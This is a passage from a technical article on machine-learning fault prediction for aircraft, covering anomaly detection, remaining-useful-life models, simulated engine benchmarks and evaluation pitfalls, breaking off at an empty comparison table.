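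Another remedy is a normal-behaviour model, which predicts the readings a healthy part would give under the day's conditions. In *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults*, Ameri, Montana and colleagues describe one that Rolls-Royce and the University of Sheffield built for airline engines. A small network with three hidden layers of 32 units uses altitude, aircraft speed, outside temperature and the speed of one engine shaft to predict temperatures and pressures through the engine, with an average error below 1%.

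To train a normal-behaviour model, engineers reduce the average squared difference between prediction $\hat x_t$ and measurement $x_t$,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\hat x_t)^2 .$$

Once the model is in use, the difference $r_t = x_t - \hat x_t$, called the residual, is the evidence of a fault. Residuals are noisy, so the software smooths them. Su, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Aircraft Bleed Air System Fault Prediction based on Encoder-Decoder with Attention Mechanism*, predicted the normal state of A320 bleed systems with LSTMs and then applied an exponentially weighted moving average to the residuals. In its standard form, this is

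$$z_t = \lambda r_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latest flight contributes a fifth of the new value. If healthy residuals vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 psi, the smoothed values have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, or one third of a psi. The customary limit of three standard deviations is then 1 psi. In this invented example, in psi, the valve begins to stick before flight 3:

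| Flight | Measured | Predicted | Residual | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6 | 43.2 | +0.4 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 42.1 | −0.7 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 44.0 | −1.7 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 41.5 | −2.4 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 42.3 | 43.8 | −1.5 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 40.4 | 42.6 | −2.2 | −1.19 |
| 7 | 40.9 | 43.0 | −2.1 | −1.37 |

A limit on the raw pressure would not work here, because the sticking valve gives a higher reading on flight 5 than the healthy valve gave on flight 2. A limit of three standard deviations on single residuals would also miss the fault, because none of them reaches it. The smoothed value exceeds its limit on flight 6, and if the rule requires two exceedances in a row, the system sends the alert after flight 7. By then, the valve has made five flights with the fault, so if it had failed after four, there would have been no warning.

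Leoni, Tanelli and Palman, in *A New Comprehensive Monitoring and Diagnostic Approach for Early Detection*, use a similar rule for helicopter transmissions. They average an anomaly score over seven flights and raise an alert only if at least two of the averages exceed three standard deviations. On three helicopters, the system flagged both known faults two or three days before people observed the damage, but two faults are far too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

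Such caution is necessary because fleets are large. If residuals follow a bell curve, a healthy valve's residual is more than three standard deviations from the mean on 0.27% of flights. In a fleet of 200 twin-engined aircraft that each make 1,500 flights a year, issuing an alert after every such flight would produce about 1,600 false alerts a year for this one measurement. Ameri and colleagues set their threshold so that at most 2% of healthy data points raised an alert. The system caught 82% of the faults, but faults were so rare that only 1.5% of its alerts were correct. The faults in that test affected fuel use and maintenance costs, not safety.

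A network that predicts more accurately does not always detect faults better. The network that Su and colleagues built predicts a measurement's next value partly from its recent values. If a pressure falls slowly, the low readings become inputs and the network may predict another low reading, which leaves only a small residual.

### Autoencoders and the trouble with averages

An autoencoder can check many sensors together. One half of the network compresses the $d$ readings into a smaller set of numbers, and the other half tries to rebuild the readings from that set. Engineers train it on healthy flights to reduce the reconstruction error,

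$$E = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2 .$$

The compressed version is too small to store each reading separately, so the network relies on patterns in the readings. For example, the left and right bleed pressures normally rise and fall together, so one number can represent both. If only the left pressure drops, the network cannot rebuild the pair accurately and the error grows.

Autoencoders can be trained without examples of failure. *Aircraft Fleet Health Monitoring with Anomaly Detection Techniques* describes how a major European airline struggled to label the health of a cooling unit. The labels were too poor for ordinary supervised training, so the researchers trained autoencoders on the sensor data instead.

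But reconstruction error has performed badly on early bleed-air faults. Lin and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the flights in the run-up to a fault. On average, 60% of the best classifier's alerts were correct, compared with 23% for the best of five specialised anomaly detectors. The anomaly detectors did little better than choosing flights at random, which would have scored about 18% if the test flights had the same mix as the whole dataset. The comparison favours the classifiers, because their training data included earlier flights from the run-up to the same faults.

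Lin and colleagues attribute this to the wide variation among healthy flights, which can produce errors as large as those from a weak early symptom. Averaging probably adds to the problem, because a fault that disturbs one of 17 sensors for 5% of the flight affects only one in 340 of the averaged terms.

Correcting for flight conditions first can help. Ameri and colleagues feed their autoencoder only the residuals from the engine model, and *RAVEN* describes a similar two-stage design for jet engines under test. The Rolls-Royce system also uses a different anomaly score. It compares the compressed version of the latest flight, $u_i$, with the average $m_i$ of the same engine's recent flights:

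$$s_i = \lVert u_i - m_i \rVert^2 .$$

During training, an extra term in the loss penalises the network for representing two flights by the same engine very differently if they took place close together in time. The penalty shrinks as the time between flights grows, which allows for normal wear. After maintenance, the software resets or adjusts the engine's history, since a repair can change its normal readings. The score responds to rapid changes, but it could miss a fault that develops as slowly as wear, because the average would shift along with the readings.

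A fleet's normal behaviour also changes over time. Over six years, the make-up of the Rolls-Royce fleet changed by about 7% a year and its mix of routes by about 6%. The engine model predicted turbine gas temperature with steadily larger errors until the researchers retrained it on newer data. They did not have enough labelled faults to check whether the system had also become worse at detecting faults.

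### Failure within the next ten flights

A classifier gives each flight a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The label $y$ is 1 if a failure followed within $N$ flights and 0 if not. The usual loss is class-weighted cross-entropy,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[w_1\,y_i\log p_i + w_0\,(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The loss is much larger for confident mistakes. Before weighting, an output of 0.5 for a flight shortly before a failure gives a loss of 0.69, while an output of 0.01 gives 4.6. The weights $w_1$ and $w_0$ compensate for the rarity of failures. If one flight in ten has the label 1, setting $w_1$ to 9 and $w_0$ to 1 gives the two groups equal total weight.

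But the weights also distort the output by multiplying the odds by $w_1/w_0$. With weights of 9 and 1, an output of 0.7 means a real probability of only about 21%. Leaving out some healthy flights during training has a similar effect. Unless someone corrects the output for this, an engineer who reads 0.7 as a 70% chance of failure will remove far too many healthy parts.

IJzermans trained his models to predict cockpit warnings within the next ten flights, not confirmed failures. A warning can disrupt the timetable even if the workshop later finds nothing wrong, and the aircraft records the exact time of each warning. The models' inputs were the phase of flight and, for each engine, the temperature and pressure of the bleed air and two shaft speeds. He excluded the flights on which warnings occurred and ignored repeats of the same warning, because the crew already knew about those faults.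 In use, the models predicted a warning only when the moving average of its probability over successive flights crossed a threshold.

Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets can make a classifier look better than it is, because consecutive flights with the same valve resemble one another and end up in both sets. IJzermans's test results were too optimistic when he tried this, so he kept all the flights between one warning and the next in the same set.

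### Estimating the flights that are left

For RUL regression, the input is usually a sliding window of recent readings. Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, worked with simulated engines. Each of their windows contains 14 sensor readings from each of 40 consecutive flights, and the label is the number of flights left at the end of the window. The window advances one flight at a time, so an engine that lasts 200 flights provides 161 examples. The loss is

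$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is the true number of flights left and $\hat y_i$ the estimate. Hossain and colleagues cap the label at 125 flights, because the readings of a healthy engine say little about how long it will last.

Squared error has two drawbacks for maintenance. It penalises an estimate that is 20 flights too long as much as one that is 20 flights too short, although only the first would leave a failing part on the aircraft. It also pulls estimates towards the average. If half of all valves with a certain set of readings fail after 20 flights and the other half after 180, the best estimate by squared error is 100 flights, when none of them fails. This is a reason to prefer classification for faults that appear suddenly, as bleed faults did in KLM's experience.

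Another difficulty is that a part removed in working order has no RUL label. IJzermans dropped the flights that no warning had yet followed, which made up a small share of his data, but for a reliable part this would discard most of the record. A survival loss keeps them. The network estimates $q_k$, the chance that the part will fail on the $k$th flight from now if it has lasted until then. A part that failed on flight $m$ contributes

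$$-\log q_m - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\log(1-q_k)$$

to the loss, and a part that was still working when mechanics removed it after $m$ flights contributes

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log(1-q_k).$$

These terms correspond to the failed and censored terms in the earlier pump calculation, except that the chance of failure now depends on the sensor readings. The same output gives the probability of failure within $N$ flights, $1-\prod_{k=1}^{N}(1-q_k)$. If every $q_k$ is 2%, the chance of failure in the next ten flights is 18%.

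### How wrong could the estimate be?

A planner who receives an estimate of 80 flights needs to know whether the part could fail after 30. One way to find out is to train the network to estimate a quantile of the remaining life instead of its average. The loss for quantile $\tau$ is

$$\ell_\tau(y,\hat y) = \max\bigl(\tau(y-\hat y),\;(1-\tau)(\hat y-y)\bigr).$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss penalizes each flight of overestimate nine times as heavily as a flight of underestimate. Training therefore pushes the network towards an estimate that about 90% of parts will outlast. A second output with $\tau = 0.9$ gives the upper end of an 80% interval.

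Engineers can also calibrate the interval on parts they kept out of training, a method called conformal prediction. Suppose they kept out 99 engines, make one estimate for each, and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 35 flights, they add a margin of 35 flights either way to each new estimate. This interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, provided the new engine comes from the same population as the 99. New routes and engine modifications undermine that condition, so an interval calibrated several years ago may be too narrow today.

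Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their estimates vary. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data contained few similar cases. Agreement is less informative, because networks trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

### Building in physics

A hybrid model combines a network with engineering knowledge. In one common form, a physics model calculates the expected pressure and a network adds a correction for whatever the equations leave out, such as differences between individual engines. The network has less to learn, so it may need data from fewer flights. But IJzermans notes that adequate physics models of complex aircraft systems are often unavailable. According to Ameri and colleagues, Rolls-Royce has long used physics-based algorithms successfully, but designing and recalibrating them takes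 experts a lot of time.

Physics can also guide the choice of inputs. For the Rolls-Royce model, Ameri and colleagues use shaft speed as the input and treat fuel flow as one of the outputs to check. The engine's controller adjusts the fuel to hold a shaft at the required speed, so an engine that becomes less efficient burns more fuel at the same shaft speed. If fuel flow were an input, the network could use the extra fuel to predict the higher temperatures, and part of the fault would not appear in the residuals.

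Helicopter monitoring uses physics earlier, before the data reach the neural network. In the study by Leoni and colleagues, sensors take 40,000 vibration readings a second. The onboard computer condenses these into as many as 18 indexes, each designed to reveal a particular kind of damage, such as a cracked gear tooth or a pitted bearing. The autoencoder receives only these indexes and the flight conditions.

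### Telling an engineer why

A mechanic can't tell where to look from an anomaly score alone, so Leoni and colleagues rank the inputs by how badly the autoencoder reconstructed each one. For a damaged gear bearing, the largest error was in an index designed to reveal pits and cracks in bearings. For a faulty swashplate, the assembly that controls the angle of the rotor blades, the largest error was in an index for damage to gear surfaces, a less direct clue. The ranking also helps prevent false alerts, because the software discards any anomaly whose largest error is in a flight condition such as airspeed.

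A ranking of this kind identifies the most unusual reading, but may not identify the cause. Low bleed pressure can come from a sticking valve, a leaking duct or a fault in the line to the pressure sensor. An engineer still has to work out which one is responsible, and may be misled if the software presents the top-ranked reading as a diagnosis.

*Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic via Expert Indicator Aggregation* (2015) presents a method that builds hundreds of yes-or-no indicators from experts' knowledge of the early signs of engine trouble. Engineers can interpret each indicator directly, unlike an autoencoder's compressed numbers, which have no agreed meaning. In the monitoring service the paper describes, a human operator must confirm an anomaly before the airline receives a maintenance recommendation.

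### Where simpler methods do as well

IJzermans compared a convolutional network with a random forest on the same KLM flights. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Each tree sorts flights by a series of tests, such as whether the highest pressure during the climb exceeded a certain value. His forest had 300 trees and used summary statistics for each flight, while the network used the recordings themselves.

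| Measure | Random forest | Convolutional network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flight shortly before a warning scores higher than another flight | 0.627 | 0.618 | 0.5 |
| Precision averaged over all thresholds | 0.182 | 0.155 | About 0.1 |

Both models beat guessing by a modest margin, and the network did no better than the forest. IJzermans concluded that the forest was the more accessible choice for airlines at the time because it was easier to tune and interpret. He expected deep learning to have more potential in the long run, since a network that works from raw recordings could be reused on other aircraft systems without new summary statistics.

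More recent results are mixed. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, DLinear was the best method for predicting the next few readings. It splits a signal into a trend and a remainder and forecasts each as a weighted sum of past values. In eight of the nine sets of flights, it had the lowest error of the ten models trained on the full data, which included several transformers. When the researchers trained it to reconstruct healthy flights, 29% of its alerts were correct, compared with 23% for the best specialised anomaly detector.

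In classification, by contrast, DLinear did poorly, and a transformer designed for that task had the best average score. MultiROCKET, which applies a large number of fixed filters and trains only a simple linear classifier on their outputs, ranked third among the nine classifiers and beat four of the six neural networks. The benchmark did not include a random forest, so it cannot show whether the KLM result would still hold.

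Tree models also remain competitive at predicting remaining useful life (RUL). Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study that used boosted trees, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. On one set of simulated engines, the boosted trees had a lower error than any of Hossain and colleagues' own networks. The two studies may have prepared the data differently, however. On real engines, Ameri and colleagues found that their two-stage network separated faults from healthy flights better than principal component analysis, a standard linear method.

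If engineers already know what a fault looks like, they may need only a rule, like Boeing's alert for torn seals on the 737 MAX valve, instead of a trained model. A rule is easy to check and needs few examples of past failures, but it will miss a fault that produces different signs.

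## How well do the models do on simulated engines?

To test an RUL model properly, researchers need many records of engines that ran until they failed, and few such records exist. NASA's *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* explains that machines that run to failure often lack the sensors to record it, while operators of closely monitored machines repair them before they fail. Wearing out healthy engines on purpose would be slow, expensive and often dangerous. According to *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), manufacturers and operators are also reluctant to share the data they have, partly for legal reasons. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulated engines.

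### Two simulated fleets

C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is NASA's computer model of a large turbofan engine, and the best-known set of simulated failures has the same name. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) created the data by giving each simulated engine a random amount of initial wear, then making the airflow and efficiency of a part deteriorate exponentially until the engine reached a limit. An engine "fails" in these data when it reaches that limit, not when it breaks down. The organisers of the PHM Challenge (2008), a contest that used data from the same simulator, compared this to a car tyre reaching its wear bars.

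Each flight supplies a single snapshot of three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* describes four subsets:

| Subset | Operating conditions | Parts that deteriorate | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | One | Compressor | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | Six | Compressor | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | One | Compressor and fan | 100 | 100 |
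| FD004 | Six | Compressor and fan | 249 | 248 |

The training records continue until failure. The test records stop earlier, and the model has to estimate how many flights each engine had left.

Arias Chao and colleagues built N-CMAPSS, a newer set of 128 simulated engines, to make the simulation more realistic. They fed the simulator altitude, speed, throttle and temperature recordings from a real airliner, so each simulated flight has a climb, a cruise and a descent. One subset has about 8,500 rows of readings per flight. The start of a fault also depends on how the engine has flown, because each part can absorb only a certain amount of energy before it begins to deteriorate quickly. In the subset DS02, an engine that made long flights reached this point after 19 flights, and one that made short flights reached it after 36. In the original C-MAPSS data, the start of a fault does not depend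 on earlier use, so a model can forecast how a fault will grow but not when it will begin.

### Two ways to score an estimate

Researchers usually report two measures. Both use the error $d_i = \hat y_i - y_i$, the estimated minus the true number of flights left, so a positive error means that the estimate was too long. The root mean square error (RMSE) is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}.$$

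It is expressed in flights and treats early and late predictions alike. The NASA score, which the contest introduced, penalises late predictions more:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}e^{-d_i/13}-1 & \text{if } d_i<0\\ e^{d_i/10}-1 & \text{if } d_i\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

| Error in flights | Squared error | NASA score |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 2,500 | 45.8 |
| −20 | 400 | 3.7 |
| +20 | 400 | 6.4 |
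| +50 | 2,500 | 147.4 |

Because the penalty is exponential, a few bad estimates can make up most of the score. One error of +50 adds as much to the score as 23 errors of +20. Ürgen and Altınel tested an LSTM on two C-MAPSS subsets, and it scored 320 on FD001 and 1,534 on FD004. FD004 has more test engines, but the score per engine also almost doubled, from 3.2 to 6.2, although the RMSE rose by only 18%.

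The score also doesn't account for how close an engine is to failure. An estimate of 120 flights for an engine with 100 left adds a 6.4-point penalty, and so does an estimate of 25 flights for an engine with five left. A planner has time to correct the first mistake but probably not the second.

### Capping the target

Most C-MAPSS studies cap the RUL label at 125 flights, so an engine with 190 flights left has the same label as one with 130. This is reasonable for training, because a healthy engine shows few signs of how long it will last, but the choice of 125 is harder to justify. *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) bases it on the shortest engine life in the training data, which was 128 flights.

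Results look better if researchers cap the test labels too. If a model estimates 120 flights for an engine with 190 left, the real error is −70 flights, but the error against a capped label of 125 is −5. The effect is greatest when a test covers engines' whole lives. One engine in FD001 lasted 287 flights, so its label would be 125 for the first 162, and a model could score perfectly on more than half of the engine's life by always answering 125. A low RMSE against capped labels may show that a model recognises an engine nearing failure, but not that it can help an airline plan engine overhauls a year ahead.

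### Results from 2026

Ürgen and Altınel's LSTM reads the last 50 flights of each engine on FD001 and the last 30 on FD004, with labels capped at 125. Its RMSE was 13.28 flights on FD001 and 15.71 on FD004. When they trained it five more times on FD001 from different random starting weights, the RMSE ranged from 13.06 to 14.82, with a mean of 13.86 and a standard deviation of 0.58. They call these runs "successfully converged", so the mean may leave out failed runs.

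On FD001, a random forest had an RMSE of 15.54, and an LSTM that reads each window in both directions had 14.44. The ordinary LSTM's runs span a range that includes 14.44, so the experiment does not show which LSTM is better. Testing on only 100 engines adds uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve, an RMSE of 13.28 has a standard error of about $13.28/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.9 flights.

The model did better at separating engines close to failure from the rest. Of the 100 test engines, 25 had 30 flights or fewer left. When one of these was paired at random with a healthier engine, the model correctly identified which was closer to failure 99.7% of the time. Many of these pairs were easy, because the healthier engine often had far more than 30 flights left.

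Hossain and colleagues report a lower RMSE on FD001, 9.99, from a combination of four networks, also with a cap of 125. But the two studies cannot have used identical test labels. Both give $R^2$, which compares a model's squared error with that of always guessing the average label:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the labels. Ürgen and Altınel's $R^2$ of 0.890 implies that $\sigma$ was about 40 flights, while Hossain and colleagues' 0.899 implies about 31. Different treatment of short records may explain some of this. The shortest test record in FD001 has only 31 flights, fewer than either study's window, so both had to pad or leave out some engines.

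Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, report an RMSE of 3.46 ± 1.71 on N-CMAPSS for TSMixer, a network of simple layers that alternately combine readings across time and across sensors. The error looks about a quarter as large as the LSTM's, but the two tests have little in common:

| | LSTM | TSMixer |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE in flights | 13.28 | 3.46 |
| Data | FD001 | Nine N-CMAPSS subsets, cruise only |
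| Input | One snapshot from each of 50 flights | 256 consecutive readings from one flight |
| Label cap | 125 flights | 28 to 43 flights |
| Estimates scored | 100, one for each engine | 614,293, spread over whole engine lives |
| Meaning of the ± figure | Spread over five training runs (0.58) | Spread over the nine subsets (1.71) |

The caps account for much of the difference. Engines in the subset DS04 last about 86 flights on average, and the cap there is 43. About half of the flights therefore have the label 43, and the labels of the rest fall steadily to zero. A program that ignored the sensors and always guessed the average label, about 32, would have an RMSE of about 14 on DS04. The same approach would have an RMSE of about 40 on FD001. TSMixer's 4.72 on DS04 and the LSTM's 13.28 on FD001 are each about a third of those figures. This doesn't make the two models equally good, but it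 shows that their raw RMSEs are a poor basis for comparing them.

In Cheng and Miao's tests on DS04, an LSTM had an RMSE of 13.97 and a GRU, a simpler recurrent network, had 13.90. By the same calculation, both had apparently learned to do little more than predict the average label.

### Fifteen studies, few shared rules

Researchers who use N-CMAPSS have to make many choices that C-MAPSS largely settles for them. Cheng and Miao list the choices in 15 earlier studies:

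| Choice | What the studies did |
|---|---|
| Subsets | Eight used only DS02, five used between four and nine subsets, and two did not report which they used |
| Sampling | From every reading to one in 1,000 |
| Window length | From 2 to 200 readings |
| Label cap | None, 65 or 120 flights in those that gave a clear rule; 11 did not report one |
| Inputs | Usually measured sensors, sometimes with values that only the simulator can supply |

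DS02 has nine engines, three of them for testing. A result on DS02 may come from hundreds of thousands of readings, but it depends on how three simulated engines wore out. A cap of 120 flights hardly matters in N-CMAPSS, because its simulated engines last about 100 flights at most.

The choice of inputs can make the task much easier. Some studies included "virtual sensors", quantities that the simulator calculates but sensors on a real engine do not measure, such as how close a compressor is to stalling. Wu and colleagues (2025) also used the simulator's health parameters, the settings that determine how worn each part is. An airline has no such readings, so it could not expect the same accuracy from the same network.

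CruiseBench fixes all these choices. Cheng and Miao then tested the effect of three of them: the label cap, the part of the flight and the data-reduction method. As the average cap fell from 44 flights to 37 and then to 33, TSMixer's average RMSE fell from 4.56 to 3.46 and then to 2.98, a total drop of 35% without any improvement in the network's design.

Using complete flights instead of only the cruise changed the ranking. On cruise data, TSMixer had a lower error (3.46) than the TCN, a convolutional network (3.89). On complete flights, the TCN's error was slightly lower (2.95, against 3.00 for TSMixer), and TSMixer's results varied much more between training runs. Both networks had lower errors on complete flights than on cruise data, but they also had almost four times as many training windows, so the improvement may not come from including the climb and descent.

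Cheng and Miao also compared two ways of reducing the amount of data. TSMixer's RMSE was 3.85 when they kept every tenth reading, and 3.69 when they kept all the readings within each window but used fewer windows. The second method was better on only five of the nine subsets, so the evidence for preferring it is weak.

### Leakage and tuning on the test set

Splitting data randomly into training and test sets can also inflate a model's score, as IJzermans found with consecutive flights at KLM. Overlapping windows make this worse, because each 30-step window shares 29 steps with the next when windows advance one step at a time.

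Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect on vibration data from a bearing test rig. Their network, trained to identify which stage of its life the bearing had reached, was 99.9% accurate when they split the windows randomly. When they divided the recording into separate blocks before making the windows, average accuracy fell to 30%, about what guessing would achieve. The 30% figure is uncertain because there were few data and individual runs varied from 20% to 60%. The experiment also does not show how much leakage inflates results for engines. On C-MAPSS, Shamim and colleagues used only the block method, which can still put different parts of one engine's life in the training and test sets.

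NASA's separate test engines prevent this kind of leakage only if researchers use them. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) found that only 11 of 40 publications used the full training and test sets as intended. More than half used FD001, the simplest subset, which remains a common choice. For example, *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) tests only on FD001 to save money, computing and time.

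Testing a model on separate engines is less useful if researchers choose the model by its score on those engines. In 2008, the PHM Challenge organisers let teams see their test scores during the contest, and many people pointed out that a team could adjust its model until the score improved. The organisers therefore added a final test set and kept its scores secret until the contest closed.

Researchers still select models by their test scores. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, chose the settings with the lowest test RMSE, "following C-MAPSS practice", and warn that their results may be optimistic. Cheng and Miao checked each network on the test engines during training and recorded its best result, which makes the CruiseBench figures somewhat optimistic too.

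Choosing settings by their test scores can produce an apparent improvement by chance alone. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings whose test scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.58, the spread in Ürgen and Altınel's repeated runs. The best of the 20 would typically have an RMSE about 1.1 flights below the average. Hossain and colleagues report an improvement of about the same size, from 11.12 for the best earlier network they compare with to 9.99 for their own. Their improvement may be real, but confirming a gain of this size requires a test set that played no part in choosing the model. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) addresses this by setting aside 15 of FD001's 100 training engines for choosing the settings.

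### What the simulation leaves out

Airlines maintain their engines throughout the engines' lives, and a repair can suddenly change an engine's normal readings. In N-CMAPSS, Arias Chao and colleagues represent maintenance between flights as small random changes in each part's condition, which occasionally improve it slightly, rather than as explicit repairs. They also speed up ageing, so the simulated engines fail within about 100 flights, whereas real ones last for thousands. An error of 3.46 flights on a simulated engine therefore can't be applied to a real one.

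The simulated sensors are noisy but otherwise reliable. Arias Chao and colleagues had no real data for measuring the noise, so they assumed it followed a bell curve. Real sensors can also drift, stick or lose their connection, and a model trained without examples of these faults may misclassify a faulty sensor as a faulty engine.

Simulated faults are also more uniform than real ones. In N-CMAPSS, they affect only the airflow and efficiency of the engine's main rotating parts, and apart from random noise, the damage after $t$ flights with a fault follows

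$$D(t)=e^{a t^b}-1,$$

where $a$ lies between 0.001 and 0.003 and $b$ between 1.4 and 1.6. With middle values, the damage after 40 flights is ten times the damage after 10. A network trained on many such curves has a good chance of recognising another one. It may have no useful response to a failure mode that was missing from its training data, such as an oil leak or a cracked bearing. Arias Chao and colleagues suggest adding more fault types, as well as vibration sensors and detectors for metal particles in the oil.

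Simulated labels are exact because the simulator records when each engine reaches its limit. In airline records, some healthy parts are marked as failed, some dates are wrong, and some parts were removed before they failed. Yan and colleagues imitated early removal by training on short, anonymous fragments of C-MAPSS records, most of which did not include the failure. With a tenth of the fragments from FD002, their method had a normalised error of 0.26, compared with 0.63 for ordinary training, which could use only the fragments that ended in failure. However, the fragments were a random selection, whereas airlines often remove parts because they look unhealthy.

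Failures are also far more common in the test data than in service. A quarter of FD001's test engines were within 30 flights of failure. If a model detected 95% of these engines and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, about 94% of its alerts would be correct. If only 0.2% of cases were close to failure, as in the earlier pump-fleet example, about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

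## How well do they predict faults on aircraft in service?

Results from real airliners vary far more than those from simulated engines. A network can identify the flights before a failure almost perfectly for some faults, but does little better than guessing for others. The results also depend heavily on how researchers test the model, because a weak test can make a poor model look ready for service.

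### What a sound test involves

In service, a model makes predictions about flights later than any it was trained on. Engineers can reproduce this in testing by training the model on flights up to a certain date, choosing its settings on the next few months of flights and testing it on the months after that. If they split the flights at random instead, the model may be trained on a worn valve's flights in June and then tested on the same valve's condition in May.

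Splitting the data by date leaves the same aircraft in both the training and test sets. To test whether the model works on unfamiliar aircraft, engineers must exclude all flights by some aircraft from training. They also need to track parts by serial number, because mechanics may move a valve from a training aircraft to a test aircraft. The most demanding test uses flights that are later than the training data and by aircraft excluded from it.

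Engineers should set the alert threshold before they look at the test results, because much can depend on it. *Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft Components Through Sparse Event Logs*, a Turkish study of maintenance records, tested the DeepHit network at three thresholds. At 0.25, the network came closest to predicting the real total of maintenance events, but it found significantly fewer of the real events than at 0.10. Some of its predictions concerned the wrong parts, which a planner who checked only the total would not have noticed.

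The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live flights but nobody acts on its alerts and the usual maintenance continues. This exposes the model to problems that a cleaned historical dataset may not contain. *Lessons Learned from Aircraft Component Failure Prediction using Full Flight Sensor Data* lists many that Wang, Puigh and colleagues have encountered at Boeing. Flight data arrives late or out of order, parameters change names or units, and timestamps can jump back by almost 24 hours. A silent trial also lets engineers see what happens when nobody responds to an alert, which they can no longer observe once mechanics start removing parts.

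Engineers compare each alert with the workshop's findings. Wang and colleagues at Boeing recommend using several records to decide whether and when a part failed, because mechanics also remove parts for upgrades, cleaning or use on another aircraft. In one field that should have contained only four positions on the aircraft, they found 166 different entries. To date a failure, they look for when the airline first deferred the repair under the minimum equipment list.

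### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Suppose that a fleet makes 100,000 component-flights (one flight by one valve), and that 100 of them come shortly before a failure. A model has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means that it gives an alert on 1% of the healthy component-flights:

| | Failure follows soon | No failure follows soon |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 999 |
| No alert | 10 | 98,901 |

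The model is right on 98,991 component-flights, so its accuracy is 99.0%, but a program that never gave an alert would be right on 99,900, or 99.9%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is more revealing, and here it is only 8% (90 of 1,089). The model gives false alerts on 1% of fault-free component-flights, yet 92% of its alerts are false. Either figure could be called the "false-alarm rate", so anyone who quotes one should state which they mean.

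If engineers could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05% without losing recall, the model would give about 50 false alerts and its precision would rise to 64%. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + F(1-\pi)},$$

where $R$ is the recall, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of component-flights that precede a failure. With these values of $R$ and $\pi$, a precision of 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

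Showing that a model is this good takes a lot of data. If it gives no false alerts on 6,000 independent healthy flights, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.05% (at 95% confidence). Recall is even harder to establish because failures are rare. If a model catches nine failures out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

These figures also count flights, whereas an airline wants to prevent failures. If the 100 flights are the last ten before each of ten failures, 90% recall could mean that the model flagged nine of the ten flights before every failure, or that it flagged all ten before nine of the failures and none before the other. The 999 false alerts could come from one bad sensor or from hundreds of healthy valves. Wang and colleagues at Boeing report that predictions often flip between "will fail" and "will not fail" on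 consecutive flights, so they combine the predictions into alerts that an airline can act on. They then count how many failures had an alert, how many had none and how many occurred after an inspection had found nothing.

Engineers should record the lead time for each failure that the model predicts. An average of 30 flights could mean that half the alerts came 58 flights ahead and the other half only two. Engineers also need to set minimum and maximum lead times before the test. If the airline needs five flights to obtain a spare, an alert two flights before the failure should count as a miss. Without a maximum, a model that gave an alert on every flight would be counted as correct for every part that eventually failed.

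### Four recent tests on airline data

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show how much test designs differ. Lin and colleagues test warnings of bleed-air faults in their Pneuma benchmark. *Leveraging Large Self-Supervised Time-Series Models for Transferable Diagnosis* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) looks for bleed-air faults on the C919, a new Chinese airliner, using a network also trained on Airbus data. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (Zhang, Prakash and Tang, 2026) estimates the remaining life of compressors that supply air to the cabin and other systems. The Turkish study forecasts maintenance from records alone.

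| Study | Parts and fleet | Failures | Split | Simpler baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
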